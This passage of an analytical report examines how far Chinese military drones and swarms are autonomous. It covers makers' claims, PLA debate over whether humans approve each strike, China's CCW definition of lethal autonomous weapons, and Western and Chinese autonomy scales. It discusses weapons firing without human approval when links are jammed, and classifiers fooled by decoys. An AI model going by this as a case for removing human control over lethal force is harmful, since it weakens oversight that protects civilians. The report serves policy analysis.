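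Even if Esper's description was accurate, the advertisement would not show what the operator does. "Full autonomy" could mean that the drone flies from take-off to landing without help, which is what the term meant for the Condor. A "targeted strike" could be an attack on coordinates that an officer entered before launch, or on a vehicle that the drone chose. Esper warned about what sellers advertised and cited no demonstration in which a drone selected a target and fired.

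A subsidiary of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation unveiled the JARI boat, a multi-purpose unmanned vessel, at a defence exhibition in September 2018. Kania writes that its designers reportedly intended it for the PLA Navy and for export as a warship. Visitors to an exhibition can see a boat's hull, sensors and weapons, but not whether its software waits for an operator before firing. Kania writes more generally that nobody can readily tell from a system's appearance how far it is autonomous and how far people control it remotely. She infers only that the Navy's unmanned boats may operate with "some autonomy".

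In October 2020 a social media account run for the Air Force's swarm contest announced that CETC, a state-owned electronics group, had created China's first operational drone swarm. A video showed a flight test in which fixed-wing drones, coordinated with ground forces, scouted and made precision strikes. The video is stronger evidence of the ability to attack than an exhibition stand, but it doesn't show whether a person or the software chose the targets. The Diplomat inferred that at least part of the swarm's technology may have come from the contest.

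**Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System.** Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, showed this system at the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024. It is the only one of the four whose maker described the operator's part in the attack. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that the system dispatched drones during a PLA exercise, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, made strike plans and distributed firing information. According to a video in Norinco's booth, it did almost all of this autonomously, except for giving the commands to fire.

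By that description, the system keeps a human in the loop, at about step 5 of Sheridan's ten-step scale, but automates most of the work that leads up to the decision. An officer who receives a finished plan for twelve vehicles might check each one or approve them all with a single command, and the maker's phrase is consistent with either. Defense One also lists follow-up strikes among the system's functions but doesn't explain whether each needs a new command. In its view, such systems blur the line between human oversight and machine execution.

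The PLA exercise makes the Norinco case better evidence than a sales display alone. But the statement about firing commands comes from the maker's video, so the exercise doesn't independently confirm it.

As reported, none of these makers assigns its product a level on any autonomy scale. Their claims are also weak evidence of how the PLA uses its weapons, especially for export products, because foreign buyers set their own rules for firing. In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon", and she warned that public disclosures might include deliberate misdirection. Reported use can also differ considerably from the advertising. In a PLA exercise on the Qinghai–Tibet plateau in August 2019, people remotely operated the mine-clearing robots, which sent images to a control centre inside a tank, according to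 Janes' *Chinese armoured units conducts high altitude drills with unmanned systems*. This was a single drill reported by state television, but it took place five years after the Army began testing autonomous vehicles in contests.

### Why counting interventions doesn't show who approves a strike

Counting interventions works well for driving or flying, where people usually take over because something has visibly gone wrong. Fewer takeovers mean better software, as long as the judges define a takeover and the course stays the same. The count works less well for attacks, which an officer may have to approve even when everything works perfectly.

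Suppose evaluators test a system like Norinco's in 40 simulated attacks. The machine finds every target and plans every strike, and an officer gives the command to fire each time. The evaluators would record 40 interventions if they counted every human action, but none if they counted only unplanned takeovers. The same system could therefore look either heavily dependent on people or completely independent of them.

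Under the narrower definition, the count has the same limitation as Curtin's formula for underwater robots. Two patrol drones that need equally few route corrections get the same result, even if one waits for an officer's approval before firing each missile and the other fires by itself. If neither carries weapons during the trial, this difference may never appear.

Under the broader definition, supervision counts as failure, which creates a different problem. An officer on the loop who stops an attack on a farm lorry is doing their job, but the drone's count still goes up by one. A team that wanted a low count would have a reason to discourage its operators from stepping in.

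A commander who sees that a drone needed no human intervention in hundreds of hours of flying may be more willing to let it attack alone. That would be a mistake if the evidence covered only flying. A trial would be much more informative if it recorded route corrections, approvals, refusals and aborted attacks separately. Even then, the number of approvals would reflect the rule the evaluators chose.

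## Who decides to fire, in Chinese military writing

PLA officers and military theorists discuss the human decision to attack more directly than the engineers do. They usually discuss it as part of "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the PLA's name for war shaped by artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. They rank levels of autonomy by the stage warfare has reached and by where people stand in relation to the fighting, rather than by scoring individual aircraft.

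In 2021, CNA, an American research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, surveyed articles in Chinese state media for *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, looking for the advantages and problems that the writers expected from military AI. It found arguments for and against human control, and concluded that the PLA had not yet reached the official consensus on the basic attributes of AI that it would need before it could write doctrine. A survey of published articles can show the range of opinion that editors will print, but not what orders a drone unit has or which opinions influence the people who write those orders.

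### Stages of war and the place of people

Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes how PLA writers divide recent and future war into stages. In the present "informatized" stage, networks connect sensors, commanders and precision weapons. In the future "intelligentized" stage, unmanned systems do the fighting, and people move to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns. PLA writers also expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and human officers complementing each other in command.

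In the first of these stages, an officer watches the patrol drone's video and fires at the launcher. In the second, an officer at a distant headquarters orders an unmanned force to keep a road clear of launchers for a week. That officer still commands the force but may never see the vehicles its drones destroy. "Collaborative" also leaves open whether the officer or the software prevails when the software identifies a launcher and the officer sees a farm lorry.

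On 7 May 2020, a contributor to PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, warned of a similar progression, in which human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear at every level from tactics to strategic decisions. Supervision weakens when a drone's officer has less and less time to use a veto, and disappears when the officer has no veto.

In 2017, Kania reported in The Strategy Bridge's *The Human Factor in the "Unmanned" Systems of the People's Liberation Army* that PLA theorists had begun to use the American distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. She also found the distinction in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones. She thought the PLA seemed less averse than the US military to taking people out of the loop when that might bring an advantage, but she also saw a strong interest in combining people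 and machines. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then headed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected the highest form of future intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

Liu ranks the human-machine hybrid highest, whereas most engineering scales put a machine that needs no people at the top. A commander who accepted Liu's ranking would have no reason to treat the removal of people as progress. But Liu was ranking kinds of intelligence, and a hybrid could still let software make the final decision to fire. For example, an officer might choose the area and the type of target and leave the rest to the drone.

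### Speed, jamming and numbers

Chinese military writers most often cite speed as the reason for taking people out of the decision to fire. On 18 May 2021, a contributor to PLA Daily (2021) described how the time needed to complete the OODA loop had shrunk over five wars. The last column below, calculated for this report, shows the share of each cycle that an officer would use by taking 30 seconds to approve a strike.

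| War | Length of the cycle | Share taken by a 30-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days | 0.01% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours | 0.3% |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | 2.6% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 5% |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Nearly real time | Most of it |

The best version of the argument is that everything around the officer has become faster, so an approval that nobody would have noticed in 1991 can now be the longest step. The writer concluded that war was entering an age of "instant kills" (秒杀), in which an advantage may last only a moment.

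The figures support a weaker conclusion than that. They probably don't all measure the same thing, since three days sounds like the time needed to plan a round of air strikes, and ten minutes like the time from sighting a target to hitting it. The Nagorno-Karabakh example is also weak support for removing the officer. The writer attributes the near-simultaneity to drones that both scout and strike, and the best known of those, the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, had operators on the ground who fired its missiles. Putting the camera and the missile on the same aircraft saved the time while keeping a person in the loop.

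The same article calls decisions that rely purely on a commander's experience slow and clumsy. That supports giving commanders software to sort the data, but not letting the software fire. Speed is a much better argument for letting software fire in defence than in attack. An officer has time to look twice at a mobile launcher that will stay on the road for ten minutes, but very little time to assess a missile that will arrive in twenty seconds.

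Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, expect the pace to rise further. In *Science and Technology Daily* in January 2026, they listed trends that experts foresee for the year, including that "to find is to destroy" (发现即摧毁) will become the norm. Taken literally, the phrase means there is no step between finding a target and destroying it, but it could also mean only that the step will be very short, as it was for the drone operators in 2020.

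Pei and Shi also mention a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a hundred drones that kept formation autonomously, and they expect cheap drones to break through advanced defences by attacking in numbers too large to stop. If all hundred drones needed permission to fire within the same ten minutes, the soldier would have six seconds for each request. That is too little time to check a target properly, so the approvals would become a formality.

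But the number of requests depends on the number of targets, and a hundred drones may find only five targets, which leaves the soldier two minutes for each. If all hundred attack one radar, a single approval can cover them, and the drones can divide the work among themselves. Having many drones is therefore a strong reason not to require approval for every action of every drone, but a weaker reason not to require it for every target. This reply is weakest on a dense battlefield, such as one with an armoured column of a hundred vehicles, where there are as many targets as drones.

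Jamming is a third reason to delegate the decision to fire. In The Strategy Bridge, Kania lists operating in "complex electromagnetic environments", which include jamming, among the continuing challenges for the Air Force's drones. If a drone needs an operator's approval to fire, an enemy can disarm it by cutting its communications link. A drone authorized in advance to fire doesn't have this weakness.

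A weapon that fires without a remote operator does not depend on a link that can be jammed, but its classifier can be deceived. According to the 2020 article in PLA Daily, breaking into an opponent's systems is normal in war, and algorithms trained on large amounts of data remain fragile when someone feeds them poisoned data. If an enemy parked forty lorries with plywood tubes on their backs along a road, an officer might become suspicious at the third identical "launcher", while a drone with poor software might use up its missiles on them.

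The 2020 writer also explained why armed forces might delegate even if they distrust the technology. No great power dares to fall behind its rivals, so each adopts systems it knows are risky. The writer calls this a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side keeps its officers in the loop, a faster force can beat it, and if the other side delegates, a slower force will lose. Both sides therefore delegate, although both would be better off if neither delegated, and they end up with weapons they can't fully predict.

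This reasoning depends on delegation being an advantage. If the software is as unreliable as the same article suggests, a force that delegates may hit its own troops or waste ammunition, and keeping officers in the loop could be the better choice even against an opponent that delegates. The dilemma exists only when systems are good enough to win battles but still make dangerous mistakes.

### Error, responsibility and command

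The writers who want to keep people in the decision give several reasons, only some of which would still hold if the technology improved. Unreliability is the reason most likely to weaken as technology improves. In a 2021 survey, CNA's researchers found Chinese writers arguing that deep learning produces systems whose results are hard to interpret and trust, and that these systems are "extremely vulnerable to attacks". The same writers thought that AI could solve problems only within a set range and could not respond well to new situations. They based this last judgement on the technology of the time, so a case for human control that relied on it would need to be rechecked every year.

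The risk of escalation is a more lasting worry because it grows as the technology improves. The 2020 article describes a fully automated battlefield where AI locks on to targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war starts, and works out fast and precise strikes. The opponent has less time to react, so it has more reason to strike first. A mistaken autonomous decision at the strategic level could be catastrophic. The 2020 and 2021 writers agree that AI speeds up decisions, but differ on whether this is an advantage to seize or a danger to both sides.

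Keeping an officer in the loop only partly answers this worry. The officer's veto can stop a mistaken launch, but the pressure to strike first comes from what the opponent believes. An opponent can't see a veto inside a Chinese command post, and can't be reassured by one it doesn't know about or doesn't trust.

CNA also reports three ethical objections in the Chinese articles. Autonomous systems may be worse at telling civilians from soldiers. People may become numb to killing because, according to the articles, research shows that they grow bolder and more violent in a virtual world where they can't feel fear or the pain of death. It is also hard to establish who is accountable for what an autonomous system does in war.

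The objection about numbness is a poor argument for human approval, because it applies to anyone who kills through a screen, including the patrol drone's officer who approves a missile from a distant base. Someone who took it seriously might prefer to send soldiers to the scene, or even to leave the decision to the machine, which can't become cruel. The objection about civilians has a similar weakness, since it would no longer hold if software became better than tired officers at recognising a farm lorry.

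The most recent PLA argument for human control gives a prominent place to accountability, which doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) summarises a PLA Daily article, relying on a report in the South China Morning Post. According to this summary, PLA Daily wrote that technology can't reflect on its actions or take responsibility for its decisions, while a commander can do both and can also adjust a plan as circumstances change. It also said that leaving final decisions to commanders protects against errors that come from AI's "black-box" nature, meaning that nobody can see how the system reached its answer. Yan and Liu, the Air Force Engineering University researchers who wrote that people keep the final decision even at full autonomy, had based their argument only on the limits of machine judgement.

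The PLA's command system may also limit delegation. In *The PRC's Robotics Industry*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Cheung says that the PLA is developing systems that rely less on human oversight, but that its centralised command structure may slow the transition. Presumably, a force that expects important decisions to come from the top and hesitates to leave them to a captain is unlikely to leave them to a drone.

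Centralisation could also reduce human control over individual strikes. A senior commander who distrusts the judgement of junior officers might want a weapon that follows its instructions exactly. Such a commander would keep the order to launch but drop the captain's veto, leaving nobody in control of the individual shot. Centralised command is therefore a better reason to expect human control over missions than over each strike.

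Later studies make the PLA look more cautious than Kania judged it to be in 2017. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that, contrary to some American accounts, many Chinese experts have misgivings about using AI in military systems when it is not trustworthy enough. The experts also seem worried that China's military standards and its testing and evaluation are not robust enough. The two concerns are linked, because a commander who wants to delegate the decision to fire needs a reason to trust the machine, and weak testing does not provide one.

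The studies are compatible. Kania described a willingness to remove people where doing so is advantageous, and CSET describes doubts about whether current systems are good enough to make it advantageous. An expert who holds both views would have no remaining objection if the systems improved and the tests became convincing, but a writer who cares about accountability would still object.

### Each strike, or only the order to launch

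"Humans decide" can mean that an officer approves or rejects each target (per-shot approval), or that an officer authorises a task and the weapon selects and attacks targets within it (mission-level approval). The Week's summary of the PLA Daily article includes language that fits both. It says that the PLA prefers a model in which humans plan and AI executes, with some human oversight, which fits mission-level approval. It also says that machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions, which fits per-shot approval.

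The two arrangements differ when a patrol drone finds a launcher that nobody knew about at takeoff. When machines only suggest, the drone reports the launcher and waits. When humans plan and AI executes, the drone fires if the plan is to destroy any launcher on the road, but not if it is to destroy one particular launcher. The promised oversight might let an officer veto the strike, or it might only mean that an officer reads a report the next morning.

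An article in PLA Daily (2021), published on 18 March, divides a precision strike on an important target into finding and identifying the target, tracking it, firing, and assessing the result, with command and control running through all four steps. Unmanned scouts and algorithms search the data, recognise people or objects from biological and visual features, and predict where they will go. Humans then combine this output with their own thinking and experience to judge which targets are the core of the enemy's command system.

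The writer's example is the American search for Osama bin Laden, whom, in this account, the US military found in 2011 by analysing large amounts of data. American accounts usually give more credit to the tracing of a courier. The US president personally authorised the raid, so the example is one of per-strike approval. But if machines find targets and people decide which ones matter, an officer could either approve each shot or list the important targets in the morning and leave the drones to work through them.

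The table applies these formulas to the patrol drone. Its entries are inferences, because the writers were describing future war in general rather than a particular weapon.

| Formula | Who selects the launcher | Who approves the attack | Who can stop it | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines suggest, commanders decide (2025) | The drone proposes it | The commander | The commander, by saying no | Whatever the commander is shown, from one shot to a whole plan |
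| Algorithms find, people judge what matters (March 2021) | Both | Open | Open | One target or a list of them |
| Humans plan, AI executes (2025) | The plan or the drone | The commander, in advance | Depends on the oversight | The plan |
| People command from the rear (Iida) | The unmanned force | Officers, in advance | Officers, if they can reach the force | A task or a campaign |
| Human supervision weakens (May 2020) | The drone | Nobody, for the single shot | An officer, if quick enough | The mission |
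| Human supervision disappears (May 2020) | The drone | Nobody, for the single shot | Nobody | Everything after activation |

Only the first formula comes close to guaranteeing a decision about each strike, and even that depends on what the software shows the commander. If one command can approve a whole strike plan, as it might in Norinco's system, the final decision is an approval of the whole mission.

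The PLA Daily article's example of human control shows how broadly the phrase can apply. According to The Week, the newspaper observed that even autonomous missile defence typically relies on human operators for final decisions, for the sake of accountability. But some of these systems follow preset steps after a single authorisation. An operator who authorises the defence of a ship for the next ten minutes has made a final decision, but may not have looked at any of the missiles the system then shoots down.

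Some invented figures show what per-shot approval is worth. Suppose the drone identifies its target correctly 95 times in 100 and attacks twelve vehicles under one mission-level approval. The chance that at least one attack hits the wrong vehicle is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. If an officer checks every target and catches half of the errors, the chance falls to 1 − 0.975¹², or 26 per cent. An officer who approves everything without looking leaves it at 46 per cent, although the records would show twelve human decisions. (The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the same plywood tubes fool the drone every time, the mistakes will come in clusters.)

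Mission-level approval can be careful. A commander who authorises a mission the day before can consult intelligence officers and lawyers, exclude the stretch of road near the village, limit the drone to two missiles and have the permission expire at dawn. That may involve more judgement than a tired officer gives the fortieth request to fire of the night. But the commander can't know who will be on the road. If a bus breaks down beside a launcher at three in the morning, only someone looking at that moment, or software good enough to hold fire, can take account of it.

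The value of either kind of approval depends on the expertise of the people who give it, which the PLA had to build up. Kania recounts that in the mid-2000s instruction on drones often relied on "a single person's experience", because the PLA lacked standardised rules for operating them. Li Changyong, who took command of an Army drone battalion in 2012, compiled lengthy regulations for his unit's model himself, with help from manufacturers and technicians. Li Hao, who had moved to drones in 2010 when he could no longer fly crewed aircraft, operated the GJ-1 armed drone when it first took part in a live-fire strike, in a joint exercise in 2014. An officer who has only supervised drones, and who sees the target for six seconds, has much less to bring to the decision to fire than Li Hao, who had spent years in a cockpit.

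## China's official statements on fully autonomous weapons

Chinese diplomats have stated their views on who controls an attack mainly in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 and set up a group of governmental experts on them in 2016. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Engineers grade autonomy in five, nine or ten levels, but China's papers have mostly divided weapons into two groups, those to ban and all others.

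In 2016 China seemed to want a scale of autonomy levels. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), written for a review conference that December, listed "levels of autonomy and criteria for their determination" first among the issues that a definition had to settle. China also wanted states to distinguish automation, autonomy and remote control, and to define the human role strictly. It rejected "meaningful human control" as too vague. That is a fair complaint, since the phrase doesn't settle whether an officer who has six seconds to look at each target controls the attack.

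In the paper, China doubted that fully autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, wrote that they could not make proportionate decisions (weighing civilian harm against military gain), and expected them to make wars cheaper and more frequent. It also supported a binding protocol like the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons.

### The five features of 2018

China proposed its own definition in a position paper of April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the five features that it gave for such a weapon:

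- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
- Autonomy: there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

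In 2016 China treated the failure to tell soldiers from civilians as a danger of autonomous weapons. In 2018 it made indiscriminate killing part of its definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A drone that distinguishes its targets well therefore falls outside China's definition, even if humans have little or no control over it.

On 13 April 2018, a few days after China released the paper, its delegation said it wanted a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) records that China supported a ban on use only, which would still let states develop, produce and store the weapons. Kania notes that the written paper had dropped the 2016 call for a binding protocol, and that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement.

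### Which level meets the definition

Only step 10 on Sheridan's ten-step scale comes close to meeting China's definition. At steps 7 to 9, the drone fires before it reports, but an officer who learns of the first strike may be able to recall it before the second. Because a recall would terminate the operation, the drone falls outside the definition even though it selected and attacked a target alone. A step 10 drone attacks without consulting the operator, but it might still obey a recall order, since the scale doesn't cover whether a human can stop the machine.

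The phrase "during the entire process" is also ambiguous. If it means that nobody intervenes at any point, a single course correction would take the patrol drone outside the definition, even if it then chose and attacked targets alone for the rest of the night. If it means only that no one controls the weapon continuously, many more weapons would meet the definition.

Capability scales fit the definition even less well, because two of its five features belong at opposite ends of such a scale. Killing regardless of the target belongs near the bottom, because crude machines do it, and on the swarm scale from Xi'an, swarms can tell friend from foe at level 4 and above. Learning beyond human expectations belongs near the top, where that scale has swarms forming their own strategic intent. A weapon could have both features, for example if it taught itself new ways to attack anything that gives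 off heat, but no level on the Chinese or American engineering scales describes such a weapon. A drone that reaches a higher level on those scales by getting better at recognising targets fits the definition less closely.

### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" weapons, which it wanted a legal instrument to prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the laws of war.

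These two categories leave a gap. An unacceptable weapon is one that nobody can ever stop, and an acceptable weapon is one that people can always stop. A drone that obeys recall orders while its radio works, and keeps attacking when the enemy jams it, is neither. Five versions of the patrol drone show how wide the gap is:

| Patrol drone | Missing from the five features | Category |
|---|---|---|
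| Waits for approval before each missile, holds fire if the link fails | Autonomy and three others | Acceptable, if its use is lawful |
| Attacks launchers alone, but an officer can recall it at any time | Impossibility of termination and two others | Probably acceptable, if its use is lawful |
| Attacks launchers alone and continues when jammed | Indiscriminate effect, evolution | Neither |
| Fires at anything warm and accepts no orders after launch | Evolution | Neither |
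| Does the same, and teaches itself new ways to hunt | None | Unacceptable |

The second drone is only "probably" acceptable because "always under human control" could require more than a working recall command. The fourth is the most awkward case for China's approach because it kills indiscriminately and nobody can stop it, yet the proposed ban would not cover it because it doesn't learn. Using it against a road with civilian traffic would still be illegal, since existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks.

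China wrote that the features of unacceptable weapons should include, but not be limited to, the five it listed. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, each addition makes the ban narrower. The ban would widen only if a different set of features could also make a weapon unacceptable, and the paper doesn't describe one.

### China's requests for grading

China also returned to the idea of levels in its 2022 paper. It wanted states to regulate the use of these weapons according to the scenario and the degree of autonomous capability, and it supported "tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable ones. It encouraged more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution. It also asked the expert group to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons aimed at equipment and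 those aimed at people.

China has asked for grading but has not proposed a number of tiers or the boundaries between them. Its CCW papers of 2016, 2022 and 2025 cite neither the American engineering scales nor any of the Chinese ones. The closest link to those scales is in the 2022 paper, which describes a weapon's "killing chain" as observation, orientation, decision and action. These are the four steps of the OODA loop, on which the ACL is based, but China did not grade each step.

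It used the chain to argue that autonomy matters only where it contributes to killing, so a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern. This separates capability from engagement authority more clearly than most engineering scales do, but the example is weak because observation is the first link in China's own chain. If a reconnaissance drone mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher, and an officer has six seconds to approve a missile from another aircraft, the drone's mistake can kill the driver.

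China wanted each country to choose its own measures and how to carry them out, in light of its national situation. This would also make the tiers less binding, because two countries could put the same drone in different tiers without breaking a common rule.

### The dispute over the narrow definition

Critics argue that a ban based on this definition would cover almost nothing. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, which is one of 32 possible combinations. The combinations aren't equally likely, but few commanders would want a weapon with all five, since it could attack their own troops and they couldn't call it back.

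Kania suggested that a ban on such weapons might be only symbolic and might implicitly legitimise every autonomous weapon that lacks one of the features. The ban would not cover a weapon that had a little human involvement, could tell targets apart or had an emergency shutdown. She contrasted this with a 2011 dictionary of PLA terms, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The patrol drone would fit the dictionary's definition if it could do those three things, even if an officer could recall it.

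Although she was suspicious of the definition, she thought the PLA was unlikely to deploy such weapons, because the technology was brittle and the PLA's command culture values central control.

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five features at once leaves room for weapons that a person merely supervises, including some that China is developing. Such weapons might still fail to protect civilians in cluttered surroundings, and it would be harder to say who was responsible. He reports that China had not changed the test in its contributions through the end of the group's 2025 sessions.

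Mako also describes China as committed to "meaningful human control", which overstates how close China's position is to the campaigners'. China called that phrase vague in 2016, and the 2022 paper refers to weapons that are "always under human control". The paper's concrete test is whether people can suspend the weapon, which doesn't require anyone to approve a strike.

China argues that a broad ban would cover weapons that do no special harm. In 2022 it said that autonomy at some links of the killing chain need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology. A defender of this position could add that a definition should cover only weapons that nobody can control, because commanders can be held responsible for the rest under existing law.

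The blinding laser protocol is a good precedent for a narrow ban. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows the many lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs. However, it denies armies a weapon they might want. It also has one main test, the purpose of the design, while China's proposed ban has five.

Critics who look only at the five features of banned weapons miss the other half of the proposal, which includes a rule that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Taken literally, this rule is strict enough to prohibit a drone that keeps attacking when jammed, a weapon the PLA might want for the reasons its own writers give.

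The strength of the reply depends on who enforces the rule, and in 2022 China left enforcement to each state. In 2016 it had argued against relying on national reviews of new weapons because they differ from state to state and have no binding legal force. That objection applies equally to its own second category.

The argument also confuses how to define autonomous weapons with which of them to ban. States can define them broadly and still ban only a few. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners take this approach in their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). They define autonomous weapons as any that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input, and ask states to prohibit certain of these and regulate the others. Seven European countries proposed a similar division in 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW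 Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. They would have outlawed lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The drone that fires at anything warm would be much more likely to fall under their ban than under China's, although its owner might argue that the officer who launched it provided a responsible chain of command.

### Statements and negotiations in 2025 and 2026

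China has recently said more about procedure than definitions. Mako reports that at the UN General Assembly in October 2025, China again supported negotiating a binding instrument once conditions were "mature", meaning after states agreed on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. On 6 November, a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for urgent work towards an instrument, with 156 states in favour. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

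In its *Working paper* of 27 November 2025, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum and stressed consensus and a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns. The paper contains no definition or grading of LAWS.

Meanwhile the expert group was drafting a much broader description, of a weapon that selects and engages a target without human intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* follows the 2025 negotiations over it. Under one version of the draft, a weapon could still count as lethal even if it was used in a way that killed nobody. The 18 December version of the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) left open the possibility of changing the description or excluding certain types of system. It also stated that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

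The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript of its chair's remarks to the preparatory committee for the next review conference (United Nations, 2026). The report contained elements for an instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding. Consensus means that China did not block the report, but this is weaker evidence that China had given up its own definition than a statement saying so would be.

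The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, while the UN's disarmament chief said that a treaty was still possible. The article does not report what China said in the final session. The outcome is compatible with China's earlier position, since it starts work on a text and postpones the decision on legal force.

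The definition will matter in that work because four of the five patrol drones in the table would count as autonomous weapons under the broad description in the 2025 draft, but only one would under China's five features.

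## Chinese and Western classifications compared on one mission

Running a single mission through the Chinese and Western schemes is a quick way to find out whether they measure the same thing.

An armed drone takes off with a planned route along a road. An unexpected radar switches on ahead, and the drone works out a detour on board. It then finds a vehicle that matches its stored images of missile launchers. What happens next depends on the version:

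- In version A, the radio link works. An operator looks at the picture and approves the shot, and the drone fires. Without an answer, it would have held its fire.
- In version B, the drone is identical except for one instruction, which allows it to fire by itself when it has no link. The enemy jams the link, and the drone fires alone.

### The engineering scales

Both versions are at level 4, "Onboard Route Replan", on the Pentagon's 2005 chart of the ACL, the US Air Force's scale for unmanned aircraft. They reach that level because of the detour, and a lone drone can't go any higher. What the drone does after it finds the vehicle doesn't affect its level.

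The two versions score slightly differently under ALFUS, the American framework with three axes. Suppose the mission lasts ten hours and consists of 20 tasks. In version A, people do two of the tasks (setting the route and approving the shot) and spend a total of six minutes dealing with the drone. In version B, they do one task and spend 30 seconds less. The score for human independence is the average of two scores out of ten, one for the share of tasks done on board and one for the share of time without human contact. It is 9.45 for version A and 9.70 for version B. If mission complexity scores 5 and environmental complexity 4, the overall index rises from 6.15 to 6.23.

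But NIST, which sponsored ALFUS, also counts electronic interference as part of environmental complexity. If the jamming raises that score from 4 to 5, version B's index becomes 6.57. With these invented figures, the enemy's jamming raises the drone's grade about four times as much as removing the officer does.

Yan and Liu's five-level scale puts both versions at level III because both replan the route in real time. Expert raters might give version B more points for deciding by itself or fewer for losing its link, but neither change would move the total much within a band 25 points wide. With Yan and Liu's weights, 40 extra points for tactical decisions would add about 1.2 to the total, and 10 fewer points for safety management would subtract 1.2, so the two changes together would nearly cancel.

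### Four levels of human authority

The Department of Defense took a different approach in the 2011 edition of its long-range plan, the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011–2036*. The ACL chart comes from the 2005 edition, so a reference to "the Pentagon roadmap's levels" needs a year. The four levels of 2011 describe what people do:

1. Human operated: a person makes all the decisions.
2. Human delegated: the vehicle performs functions such as engine control by itself, once a person has switched them on.
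3. Human supervised: the system can start actions in response to what it senses, but only within the tasks that a person has given it.
4. Fully autonomous: people set goals, and the system turns them into tasks and carries them out without further contact.

Version A fits level 3 because the drone started the detour itself as part of the patrol. Version B looks like level 4, so the two versions probably fall at different levels on this scale. That placement is arguable, though, because whoever enabled the extra instruction gave the drone permission to fire, which could keep version B at level 3. Also, under the 2011 roadmap, a person can still step in at level 4 in an emergency, although perhaps after a long delay, and nobody can step in through a jammed link.

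The scale, like the ACL, rates the aircraft as a whole. Version A's level 3 therefore fits its flying but describes the shot poorly, because a person decided to fire.

### The Mitchell Institute's levels

Penney and colleagues avoid some of this by giving one aircraft several grades. Their framework for the Mitchell Institute has three categories, which they modelled on the mental tasks of combat pilots. Core covers flying and navigating. Mission covers tactics, managing sensors and releasing weapons. Teaming covers work with other aircraft. Each category has the same five levels, and the magazine version, which Taiwan's defence ministry published in Chinese, adds how much people do at each:

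| Level | Name | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low automation | Control and supervise directly, with heavy involvement |
| 2 | Partial automation | Control and supervise directly, with moderate involvement |
| 3 | Full automation | Supervise and control to a moderate extent, in special circumstances |
| 4 | Semi-autonomous | Give moderate guidance and supervision |
| 5 | Autonomous | Give minimal orders and supervision |

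Up to level 3, the aircraft follows preset rules. From level 4, a person assigns the mission and the aircraft decides how to carry it out, including the order of tasks and whether to skip some. At these levels its behaviour is logical but not always predictable. Levels 4 and 5 differ in how well the aircraft handles surprises and how often the pilot leading the formation has to step in.

Both versions of the patrol drone get the same Core grade because they fly the same detour. The Mission grade should separate them but may not. One of the magazine's examples is a drone that carries extra missiles for a piloted fighter. The flight lead chooses the weapon, the target and when to fire, yet the drone's Mission grade can range from level 1 to at least level 3. Version A could therefore be at level 3.

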